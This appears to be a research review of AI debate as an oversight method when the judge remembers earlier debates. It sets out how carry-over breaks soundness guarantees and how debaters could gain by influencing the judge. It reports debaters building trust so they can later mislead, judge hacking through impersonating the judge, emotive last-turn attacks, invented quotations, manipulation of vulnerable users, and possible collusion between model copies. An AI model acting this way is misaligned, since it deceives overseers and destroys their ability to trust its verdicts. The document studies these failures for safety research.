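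The soundness proof relies on Alice giving at least one wrong answer, which Bob can find, whenever her conclusion is wrong. That step fails with Study B. Her answers match every verdict this judge will give, so Bob has no wrong answer to find, even though her conclusion is wrong by the standard of a fresh judge.

Carry-over can stop Bob from catching Alice even when its average rate is low. In a debate with ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob may have only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false subclaim. Suppose the way Alice presents the other subclaims leads the judge to accept the false ones whenever they come up. This changes only 1.6% of the judge's verdicts, but Bob can no longer catch Alice. An experimenter who measured only the average effect might dismiss it as noise. If carry-over instead reversed 2% of verdicts on every subclaim, true or false, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim and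 having the judge reject it would fall only from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 65.

Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. The human's final verdict counts for 1 in the reward, so a judge's memory could cancel Alice's entire guaranteed reward by shifting the probability of that verdict against her by 0.4 percentage points. The average effect of the previous case on asylum judges was 0.5 points. Losing the whole guarantee is a worst case, because the shift would have to go against the honest debater in debate after debate. Carry-over that favoured each side equally often would average out, although training would then take longer to produce a clear signal.

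### Repeating the debate

Li and colleagues make up for a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice by repeating the debate. After 190 runs, Bob's chance of having caught her at least once is

1 − (63/64)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 95%.

The formula assumes that Bob's chance is the same in run 150 as in run 1. But Alice gives an average of 63 correct answers before Bob finds a lie, so a judge who sits through all the runs may reasonably have begun to trust Alice by then. The table compares several kinds of judge.

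| Who judges | Chance of catching Alice in 190 runs | In 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A new judge each time, who always recognises a lie | 95% | over 99.9% |
| A new judge each time, with a 10% chance of having a blind spot for this lie | 93% | over 99.9% |
| One judge throughout, with a 10% chance of having that blind spot | 85% | 90% |
| One judge throughout, who stops checking after 50 correct answers in a row | 54% | 54% |

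A blind spot matters little when each run has a new judge, because the next judge probably won't share it, but when one judge handles every run, it limits the chance of catching Alice to 90%. The trusting judge does worse, because she catches Alice only if a lie comes up in the first 50 runs, and later runs don't improve the chance.

A judge's memory can also harm an honest Alice. With a fixed judge who makes no mistakes, she never loses a run, so a single loss shows that Alice lied. But a judge who has answered a hundred questions about one claim may start to think something is wrong with it. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 runs.

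Designers could allow Alice a few losses, but it would then be hard to tell whether she was honest. A dishonest Alice would lose about 2.5% of runs to this judge and an honest one 1%, so telling them apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 750 runs. Ordinary noise would cause the same difficulty, but a majority vote among several fresh judges could reduce noise, while it could not remove a suspicion that all the judges shared.

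The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues repeats a single question instead of the whole debate, to measure how often people say yes. Here memory does its damage by making the answers similar to one another. If every pair of answers has correlation c, then *r* answers are worth only

r / (1 + (r − 1)c)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/c. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million answers are worth no more than 100 independent answers, which measure a probability to within about ten percentage points. The protocol has to detect an error of one-sixth of a point. A correlation of this size could easily arise if the raters had all watched the same persuasive debate that morning.

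New judges from a large, stable pool avoid these problems if they have not seen each other's debates. Changing the judge between runs therefore helps more than adding runs with the same judge. However, if everyone in the pool works on debates every day, they may gradually pick up the same habits.

### Predicting a judge whose state is hidden

An honest debater has to choose arguments before hearing the verdict. Suppose Alice has two true arguments, one based on statistics and one on a single well-documented case, and has time for only one. Most judges would accept only the statistics, but a judge who found out this morning that a debater had misled her with statistics would accept only the case. Alice could convince either judge, but she doesn't know which one she has, so she may choose the wrong argument.

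For every judge state s there is a winning statement x (∀s ∃x), but a guaranteed win requires a single statement that wins in every state (∃x ∀s). A fixed judge has only one state, so the two conditions are equivalent and the game-tree proof works without distinguishing them.

Prediction is even harder in the 2023 protocol, where Alice has to state the probability of a yes. Suppose people say yes to a question 80% of the time if they have just approved something else, and 70% of the time if they have not. If both histories are equally likely and Alice can't tell which applies, her best prediction is 75%. If the verifier asks a large pool of people whose recent histories vary independently, about 75% will say yes and she will pass. If all the raters come from the same session, the share will be close to 70% or 80%. Alice will then be wrong by about five points, thirty times the error that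 the verifier allows when K = 1, and she will lose even though her prediction was the best possible.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgment. They ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for honest debaters. More accurate models of people in general would not help Alice here, because she does not know what these particular raters did beforehand. A record of the judge's earlier cases would help if it included whatever had changed the judge.

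Hidden state is less of a problem if it varies randomly and independently from one debate to the next. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a judge who asks questions or interrupts as a "chance" player with a fixed strategy, and the same approach works for a judge whose mood varies this way. Alice can then choose the argument with the best average chance of winning.

A changing judge also causes a problem for debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who start with a set of possible verifiers and rule out those that don't fit the judge's verdicts so far. If the judge changes and gives opposite verdicts on the same transcript, no fixed verifier fits both.

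### One debate at a time

The theorems define the debaters' goals within a single debate. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a separate game for each question, in which a debater's payoff is the probability of winning that debate. Their guarantee that the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff applies only to this game.

If the judge remembers earlier debates, a debater's moves can affect later ones. Irving and colleagues argued that debates can be treated separately because they are zero-sum. A series of debates is still zero-sum when the judge has a memory, because whatever Alice gains in total, Bob loses. But the first debate can now change the second, so the debates become one long game, and the best play for the series may include moves that would be mistakes in a single debate. The theorems do not cover a debater who cares about later debates,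 so they do not show whether such a debater would lie.

A debater may not need to sacrifice the current debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are often many ways to win with a correct answer. They give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, so the judge reaches the right verdict but also receives a message about something nobody asked about.

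Holland and colleagues measured this freedom in the 2023 protocol. Alice adds a small bias to every probability she reports, up or down depending on the hidden message. When K = 1, a bias of just under 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, keeps her chance of winning within about 1.3 points of what it should be. Each report reveals almost nothing about the message, but the information builds up over a long debate. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a bias that persists in one direction over many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can detect a bias about a tenth as large as checking one round can, but gives the verifier more work.

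The human-judgment oracle in their model has no memory. They measure how much information the transcript contains, but not its effect on readers. Still, they note that a debate could reach the right verdict and also influence "subsequent judgments". If the judge has a memory, a correct verdict is therefore no evidence that the debate has left the judge's later verdicts unaffected.

### Guarantees by type of memory

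The same guarantee can survive one kind of memory and fail with another.

| Guarantee | Judge's state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best play decides a debate that the judge reads in full | Depends only on which facts the debaters have revealed | Survives |
| | Known at the start and then determined by the transcript | Survives with a changed meaning: the winner may depend on the order of arguments |
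| | Hidden from the debaters | Fails: an honest debater may have to guess which argument will work |
| The verifier needs to read only a few bits | Changes by a public rule that is easy to compute | Survives with a changed meaning: the verifier may read a few more bits, and order may matter |
| Recursive debate is complete and sound | Returns to s₀ before every verdict | Survives |
| | Changes with the subclaims the judge has already seen | Fails: either side can win wrongly |
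| Repeating the debate exposes a liar | Varies independently, with a new judge from a stable pool for each run | Survives, but needs more runs if judges make mistakes |
| | Builds up in one judge over all the runs | Fails: extra runs may add nothing |
| Repeated answers reveal a probability that Alice can predict | Varies independently among raters from a stable pool | Survives |
| | Shared by the raters and hidden from Alice | Fails: her best prediction can lose |
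| Honesty is the best strategy in each debate | Carries over to later debates that the debaters care about | Fails: the proofs do not cover the longer game |

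## What formal models exist for a judge that remembers or learns?

The existing models of AI debate give memory to the debaters and keep the judge fixed. Li and colleagues argue, for a reason other than memory, that theorists must stop treating human judgment as a black-box oracle before debate can handle more kinds of problems.

Other fields have studied verifiers that keep state or have a secret an opponent could learn. Some of their results also apply to debate.

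| Model | Field | What the judge or verifier keeps | What the other side can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning through debate | AI debate | Nothing, though some verdicts may be wrong | Which arguments the judge accepts |
| Repeated debate with fixed payoffs | AI debate | Nothing | Which arguments pay best |
| Verifiers with little memory | Complexity theory | A small state that lasts for one proof | The state, if the verifier's random choices are public |
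| Resettable verifiers | Cryptography | Nothing, because the prover can rewind them | What the verifier will check next |
| Delegated computation | Cryptography | A secret key, used for many proofs | The key, from past verdicts |
| Reused test sets | Learning theory | A fixed set of data | The quirks of that data |

### Learning what the judge accepts

The fixed-judge theorems prove that an honest debater has a winning strategy. Lechner and colleagues ask how many mistakes two debaters make while they are still learning what the judge accepts. Their judge is an unchanging verifier, v\*, and the debaters know only that it belongs to a class V of possible verifiers. Each round has five steps:

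1. A question arrives.
2. One debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer, yes or no.
3. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, take turns giving arguments.
4. Both debaters see the verdict of v\* on the transcript.
5. The environment records the right answer without showing it to them.

The right answer is the one the Proposer could defend against every possible reply. A single verdict can differ from it, because the Proposer may defend the right answer badly or the Responder may miss the flaw in a wrong one. A mistake is a prediction that differs from the right answer, which a verdict may not reveal, so the debaters cannot count their own mistakes.

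One of the paper's proofs uses a problem that can be illustrated with an archive of 20 documents. In every round, the debaters face the same question of whether the archive proves that a company knew about a defect. The judge would accept either one particular document as proof or none, and the debaters don't know which. If they cooperate, they can show her two documents per round and try all 20 in ten rounds. By alternating between predicting yes and no, they make at most five mistakes in those rounds and none afterwards. No strategy without random choices can guarantee fewer mistakes.

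The debate learning dimension generalises this number. It is the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best cooperating debaters, if they make no random choices. Lechner and colleagues define it with a tree, T, that has a branch for every prediction and transcript the debaters could choose, and a verdict and a next question at the end of each branch. In symbols,

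DLdim(V) = sup_T min_q max_h m(h, q).

Here q is a path through the tree, h is a possible rule for the right answers, consistent with every verdict on the path, and m(h, q) is the number of wrong predictions along the path if h is correct. The debaters choose the path, and the environment chooses the tree and the rule. The count includes past rounds because a later verdict can show that an earlier prediction was wrong.

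Debate normally sets the two systems against each other, which can hinder learning. The Responder loses whenever the verdict agrees with the Proposer. In the worst case, the Proposer has irrefutable arguments in every round and the Responder always loses, so judged by the worst case, a Responder who never objects is as good as any other. In one example, with such a Responder, the Proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure the Responder by regret, which leaves out rounds that no reply could have won. In the same example, debaters who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes in total, on average.

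Minimizing regret is not always enough either. Another example combines one recurring question, whose verdict always reveals the right answer, with unlimited new questions on which the Proposer must guess which of two arguments will survive a rebuttal. Whatever the Proposer does, it can lose half of the rounds on new questions. Guessing at random on the recurring question too therefore doesn't make its worst case any worse, but if only that question comes up, the Proposer is wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

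The example shows that opposed debaters can be optimal by this standard without learning. It doesn't prove that they cannot learn, because a Proposer who remembered the verdict on the recurring question would meet the same standard and make only one mistake. Cooperation also depends on both debaters wanting the right answer, and debate was meant to avoid relying on that.

### Carry-over as corrupted verdicts

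The model also lets up to *k* verdicts differ from those of v\*. Suppose the judge of the archive overlooks the decisive document the first three times she sees it. The debaters must now show her each document four times to rule it out, which takes 40 rounds, and the worst case rises from five mistakes to 20. On this problem, debaters with dimension *d* can be forced to make d(k + 1) mistakes. Choosing randomly doesn't help much, since Lechner and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d × k for debaters who do so.

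They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any class of verifiers with dimension *d*. The debaters run 4k copies of their learning method and predict whatever most copies predict. One copy, chosen at random, picks the arguments, and only that copy sees the verdict. Each bad verdict can mislead only one copy, so at least 3k copies are not misled.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. If *k* of those answers are corrupted, the best methods make at most

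k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L, the Littlestone dimension, plays the role of *d*. With 100 corrupted answers in 10,000 rounds, the error rate can be close to 1% if L is small. In the archive problem, 100 overlooked documents could cause 505 mistakes, or about 5%. With 200 documents instead of 20, the debaters could do no better than guessing. The difference arises because a no from the judge means only that these two documents did not persuade her this time.

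To apply this model to memory, let v\* be the judge in her fresh state, s₀. A round then counts as corrupted if her actual state changes the verdict:

v(xₜ, cₜ, sₜ₋₁) ≠ v(xₜ, cₜ, s₀),

where xₜ is the question and cₜ the transcript. The upper bound does not depend on why a verdict is corrupted, so it covers any memory that changes at most *k* verdicts.

This reading leaves out much of what makes memory distinctive. Carry-over is more likely to affect a share of verdicts than a fixed number. If it changed 1.6% of verdicts, as estimated for the most affected group of asylum decisions, *k* would be 0.016 × *T* after *T* rounds, and 16*kd* would be about a quarter of *d* × *T*. For any *d* of 4 or more, that exceeds the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

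The model also takes *k* as given, although the debaters' arguments affect a real judge's state and therefore how many of her verdicts change. It also counts improvement as corruption, because if the judge learns to spot a fallacy that would have fooled her when fresh, each verdict she gets right as a result differs from v\*.

Neither this model nor the repeated-game models below include a rule for updating the judge's state, like u in the previous section. With such a rule, the debaters would have to learn how the judge changes as well as how she decides.

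### Repeated debate with a payoff table

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) treat debate as one game that the same players repeat. The judge is represented only by a fixed table that gives Alice's payoff for each combination of what she and Bob could say.

If a statement is 1,000 bits long, the table has N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, far too many to write out. Both papers therefore give Alice an oracle that searches the table and returns the best reply to everything Bob has said so far. They measure her performance by external regret, the gap between her total payoff and what the best single statement would have earned. Always playing the oracle's exact answer is risky, because Bob can predict it. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader makes her choice less predictable by adding random noise to each statement's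 past score before picking the highest, and its regret after T debates grows only as √(T ln N). Ignoring constant factors, about 70,000 debates would bring the average regret per debate below 0.1.

Buzaglo and colleagues add that only a small, unknown set of *r* statements may be worth making, such as those that are grammatical and relevant. Their algorithm finds such statements as it plays. When such a set exists, the algorithm's swap regret grows as √(T r³ log r), regardless of N. Swap regret is a stricter measure that allows Alice to replace each statement with a different one in hindsight.

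If both players of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium. As Lechner and colleagues point out, this method assumes that the equilibrium answer is true. The result about low regret does not prove it.

The external regret bound of Buzaglo and colleagues also holds if the payoffs change arbitrarily from round to round, even in response to Alice's earlier choices. A judge with a memory could produce such payoffs. But the guarantee then means less, because regret is calculated from the payoffs that occurred and doesn't account for how they would have changed if Alice had argued differently from the start.

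Suppose a flashy style always earns Alice 0.6 per debate, while a careful style earns 0.5 at first and 0.9 once the judge has seen ten careful debates in a row. (The figures are invented.) If Alice uses the flashy style in all 1,000 debates, she has no regret, since in each debate the careful style would have earned only 0.5. She earns 600 in total, but would have earned 896 by using the careful style throughout.

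### Verifiers with little memory

Complexity theorists have studied proof systems in which the verifier reads a long proof but can store very little of it. Anne Condon analysed verifiers whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, n. A memory of c × log₂ n bits can be in only nᶜ states. If the verifier's random choices are public, the prover always knows the current state, and a computer can work out the prover's best move from every state. An ordinary computer could therefore work out alone, in polynomial time, anything such a verifier can learn from a prover.

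A verifier can check more if it hides its random choices from the prover. For example, it might secretly memorise one line of the proof and check that the prover repeats it correctly later. The prover doesn't know which line will be checked, so it has to be consistent everywhere. *Finite State Verifiers I* (Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer, 1992) showed that private choices make even a verifier with a fixed number of states strictly more powerful. With a prover's help, it can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve in exponential time.

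Hidden state helps the verifier here, whereas in the previous section it could make an honest Alice lose. Designers of a proof system choose the verifier's hidden state so that an honest prover passes whatever value that state takes. An honest debater has no such guarantee when the judge is privately suspicious of statistics. These verifiers also start afresh with each proof, so they resemble a judge who reads one long debate statement by statement, and they do not model what a judge carries over from one debate to the next.

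### When the prover can rewind the verifier

Forgetting can also make a judge easier to fool. Suppose a verifier checks one line of a 100-line proof and uses a stored random number to choose the line. A prover who lies in half the lines has a 50% chance of being caught. But if the prover can reset the verifier to its starting state, the verifier will use the same number again. If the first attempt shows that the verifier checks line 37, the prover can then submit a proof in which only line 37 is correct.

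Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, call a protocol resettably sound if a prover cannot get a false claim accepted even by resetting the verifier many times. Against a prover with unlimited computing power, this is possible only for, roughly, problems with short proofs that are easy to check. The verifier has a limited supply of random bits, so after enough sessions its next moves are almost predictable. Against provers with limited computing power, Barak and colleagues can do more, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their verifier computes its random choices by applying a secret scrambling function to the messages it has received. In the example, changing any line of the proof would then unpredictably change which line the verifier checks.

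Restoring an AI judge to the same saved state before every debate removes carry-over, but if that state includes the judge's random choices, a debater with many attempts may learn to predict them. Micali and Reyzin note in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model* that a verifier that keeps its state cannot be rewound in this way. They also suggest that a verifier could memorise the claims a prover has failed to prove and refuse a second attempt, which would make the verifier harder to fool.

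### Learning a verifier's secret from its verdicts

If a verifier has no secrets, a prover gains nothing by practising on it, because the prover could simulate the practice sessions alone. Micali and Reyzin show that this no longer holds once the verifier has a lasting secret. In one of their examples, the verifier has a secret password for each claim. If the prover opens with the right password, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise, the verifier sends the prover the password and continues with an ordinary proof. The prover has almost no chance of guessing the password on the first attempt, but it can repeat the password on the second.

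Nobody would use that protocol, but verdicts can also leak a secret in less obvious ways. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, designed a scheme that lets a client delegate a computation on many inputs to an untrusted worker. The client does one long calculation at the start and can then check each result quickly. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that the scheme is guaranteed to be sound only until the worker learns that the client has rejected a proof.

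A much simpler scheme from the same paper helps explain why. The client sends the worker two inputs in random order, one she needs answered and one whose answer she already knows. A worker who falsifies one answer has a 50% chance of getting caught. If the client reused the test input, a worker who had been caught would recognize it and could answer it correctly while falsifying everything else.

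Chung and colleagues give two remedies, keeping the verdicts secret or repeating the setup after each rejection. They also describe a version in which client and worker both keep state between tasks, but it works only if errors are infrequent. Later schemes in *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro, 2014) still work when workers learn the verdicts.

A judge's blind spots resemble the client's key, since the debaters don't know them at first and a dishonest debater would benefit from finding them. But the verdicts can't stay secret during debate training, because they are the reward the debaters learn from. Repeating the setup would mean finding a judge with different blind spots.

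### Reusing a test set

Statisticians meet the same problem when they test many ideas on the same data. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin flips. An analyst submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees the score of each. The analyst then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 79% on this test, but only about 50% on new questions whose answers also come from coin flips.

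In *The Reusable Holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed putting a procedure between the analyst and the test data. The analyst first estimates a result on separate training data. If the test data roughly agree, the procedure returns the training estimate, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the test data. If they disagree, it returns the test result with random noise added and deducts from a limited budget of such answers. The test set then remains reliable for many questions, even when each depends on earlier answers.

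Debaters who train against one judge for a long time are like an analyst who keeps reusing the same test data. They can learn to win by exploiting her quirks even if she forgets every debate, so a fixed judge is not necessarily safe. Adding noise to her verdicts would make her quirks harder to learn, but it would also slow down an honest debater. The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues also requires the test data to stay the same throughout, so it does not cover a judge who remembers earlier debates.

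## Can debaters gain by changing the judge for later debates?

If the judge remembers earlier debates, a debater can gain by giving up some chance of winning one debate to earn the judge's trust in later ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice concedes a disputed point she might have won. Her chance of winning this debate drops from 50% to 30%, but the judge now thinks of her as fair, and her chance in every later debate rises to 55%. In expected wins, she breaks even after four more debates and is ahead from the fifth. This does little harm if Alice always argues for true answers, but the judge's trust will help her just as much when she argues for a false one.

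In general, let the concession cost her *c* now and gain her *g* in each later debate, and suppose she values each debate at γ times the one before it. In a long series, conceding pays if

gγ / (1 − γ) > c.

With the figures above, γ has to be more than 0.8. A debater who cares only about the current debate has γ = 0 and gains nothing by conceding.

### When influence pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this kind of investment in general. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect rewards, and let the person who gives the rewards change. The result is a dynamic reward Markov decision process,

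M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions the AI system can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and corresponds to the set of the judge's states in earlier sections. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. R_θ is the score the person would give an action when in cognitive state θ.

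The same person can now score the same action differently at different times, so designers have to choose which scores count. One option is to add up the scores that the person gives at each moment:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

A debater who wants to win as many debates as possible in a series has a goal of this form, because each verdict comes from the judge as she is at the time.

In one example, an AI system can show a user conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state.

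| Steps that count in training | Total if the system never influences him | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once training takes at least three steps into account, the best policy is to turn the user into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. Scoring every step by his original preferences would remove this incentive. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, this scoring would lead the system to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

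Carroll and colleagues use the same payoffs in a second story, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it afterwards. Many people would approve of this influence and object to the conspiracy theories, but the two cases are mathematically identical. So a formula that uses only the payoffs cannot distinguish a debater who manipulates a judge from one who teaches her something useful.

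A longer horizon often makes influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, where the person can't leave the second state after entering it. In these cases, if influence raises the long-run average reward, it becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's engagement immediately but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not. Similarly, a debater that cares only about the current verdict has no reason to protect the judge's trust, and may win with a trick that makes her suspicious of honest arguments in later debates.

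### Planning, selection and reputation

The most obvious way to exploit a persistent judge is to plan ahead. The debater would have to expect the same judge to return, predict how she will change, and care about her later verdicts. It would also need the opportunity to learn to do this. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained on episodes of fewer than N steps cannot carry out any form of influence that takes N steps during training.

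Training can also favour giving up reward now for more later, even when the system does no planning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change the data they later receive. In one test, a program played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

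Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, changed the result. A steady defector earns −½ per round and a steady cooperator earns 0, so the cooperators survived and spread, although each could have earned more in any given round by defecting. Q-learning, another method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without population-based training. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection, which made its estimates of the two moves' values about equal.

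Something similar could happen if a developer trained several debaters, each with its own group of judges, and kept the one that won most often. A debater whose habits made its judges more receptive would have an advantage, even if it never planned for later debates. Capable systems may be more prone to this. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, but only when the recommenders were more than 60% accurate.

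Economists have studied a third route, reputation, in models of repeated advice. In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a decision-maker does not know whether an adviser is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who has the opposite ones. An enemy may give accurate advice while little is at stake, to build up trust, and then lie when the stakes are high. Suppose the decision-maker thinks the adviser is a friend with probability *p*, and that an enemy would tell the truth with probability *q*. After hearing something that proves true, she should raise *p* to

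p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If *p* and *q* both start at one half and *q* stays there, three true statements raise her trust from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. One lie reduces it to zero, because a friend never lies.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, 1992) considers advisers whose information is unreliable. A false forecast may be an honest mistake, so a dishonest adviser can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully exposed. If honest advisers are wrong one time in five and dishonest ones half the time, one false statement lowers a listener's confidence that an adviser is honest from 89% to only 76%.

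Both models assume that people eventually find out whether the advice was right. Judges in AI debate often won't, because the questions are too hard for them to check. A debater's reputation would then depend on how honest it had seemed. For a debater to have a reputation at all, the judge must also recognise it from one debate to the next, by a name, a style or a role. If she comes to distrust the critic, every later debater in that role will start at a disadvantage.

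### The case against

A series of debates is still zero-sum, so Bob has a reason to warn the judge about Alice's attempts to influence her. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an opponent can protect a judge within a single debate. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the solver trained without an opponent, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and the verdicts became steadily less reliable. When a critic attacked each solution, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

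An opponent does not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, identifies two conditions for a critic to be useful. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's view as a claim to check instead of just summarising it. Exposing a long campaign of influence probably requires something similar. Bob would have to notice the change in the judge before she did, and she would have to check his warning, which she may not do if Alice has already won her trust.

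It is also unclear how much the opponent has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that critics who did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) simulated training by generating many attempts and keeping those the judge rated highest. They found that extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but that optimising the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference.

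The next objection is that training usually rewards debaters for one debate at a time, which removes the incentive to plan for later ones. The way rewards are calculated can also discourage debaters from trying to change the judge for later gain. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) gave debaters eight attempts at each question and rewarded each attempt by how far it beat the average of the eight. If an earlier debate had made the judge more favourable to one side, all eight scores for that side would rise together, so its rewards would not increase.

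Developers can also rotate judges. If Alice's concession impresses one judge in a pool of 100, that judge will decide only about one in 100 of her later debates. Alice would then need about 400 more debates to break even, instead of four.

### Where the defences are weak

Rewarding debaters for one debate at a time weakens Bob as a safeguard. When Alice concedes a point to build trust, Bob becomes more likely to win the current debate. If he cares only about winning it, he has no reason to warn the judge about the concession's later effects. The reward scheme removes Alice's motive to plan such a concession, but if selection produces one anyway, Bob will not object to it.

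It is also hard to be sure that a system cares only about the current debate. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is short-sighted, and the learners in Krueger's experiments acted for future benefit even though their rewards covered only the present.

Rotation also has limits. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in every training step, so a debater could play the 400 debates it needed in less than one step. Krueger and colleagues tested a form of rotation that moved each learner to a different copy of its environment after every round. In their simple tests, this nearly eliminated investment, because the benefit went to the next learner to arrive, which was a competitor. Rotation did not work well in the simulated news service, however. In debate training, the next debater to meet the judge may well be the same model.

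Bob has no reason to object to a change in the judge that helps both debaters. No such change exists when rewards depend only on the verdict, but in training they often depend on other things too. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, penalised critiques and rebuttals that exceeded a word limit. If a human judge decided such penalties, both debaters would benefit from making her more tolerant of long answers.

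Two copies of one model might also share an interest. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a single model played both sides, and each verdict gave one side a reward of *r* and the other 1 − *r*. The total was always 1, so the model as a whole could not gain by changing the judge's verdicts. The copies would have a reason to cooperate only if the model had acquired some goal outside the debate, such as making people more willing to trust AI systems. Neither copy would then have a reason to warn the judge. They might not even have to lose a debate on purpose, since a debater can often choose among several winning arguments.

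Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AI systems that care only about reward or success in the current task may be less likely to collude, since each instance has little interest in how the others do. A debater like this would readily expose its opponent, even a copy of itself, if that helped it win the current debate, but it would have no reason to expose a change to the judge that affected only later debates.

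### What the experiments show

The closest evidence of AI systems learning to change people for later reward comes from experiments with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to earn thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. As in the conspiracy example, the model first changed the user's situation and then benefited from higher ratings.

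Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only two turns, and each started fresh, so users carried nothing over from earlier ones. There was no opponent to point out the missing drawbacks.

In their simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to recognise vulnerable users and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving normally with everyone else. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. If judges are rotated, a debater might likewise learn which few are easy to influence, and an average over the whole pool would barely show it. Using another AI system to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

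Studies of debate training give plenty of evidence that debaters exploit judges. In experiments by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first say that a solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame this behavior on the rules, which always reward the critic for winning a rejection and give it the last word. The solver's accuracy still kept rising. The published results come from one run of each version.

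Kenton and colleagues had similar trouble in early runs without a word limit. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, the critic began inventing quotations, even with a word limit.

Judges can also be exploited without a debate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with other models judging the answers. Over 150 training steps, the share of answers that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

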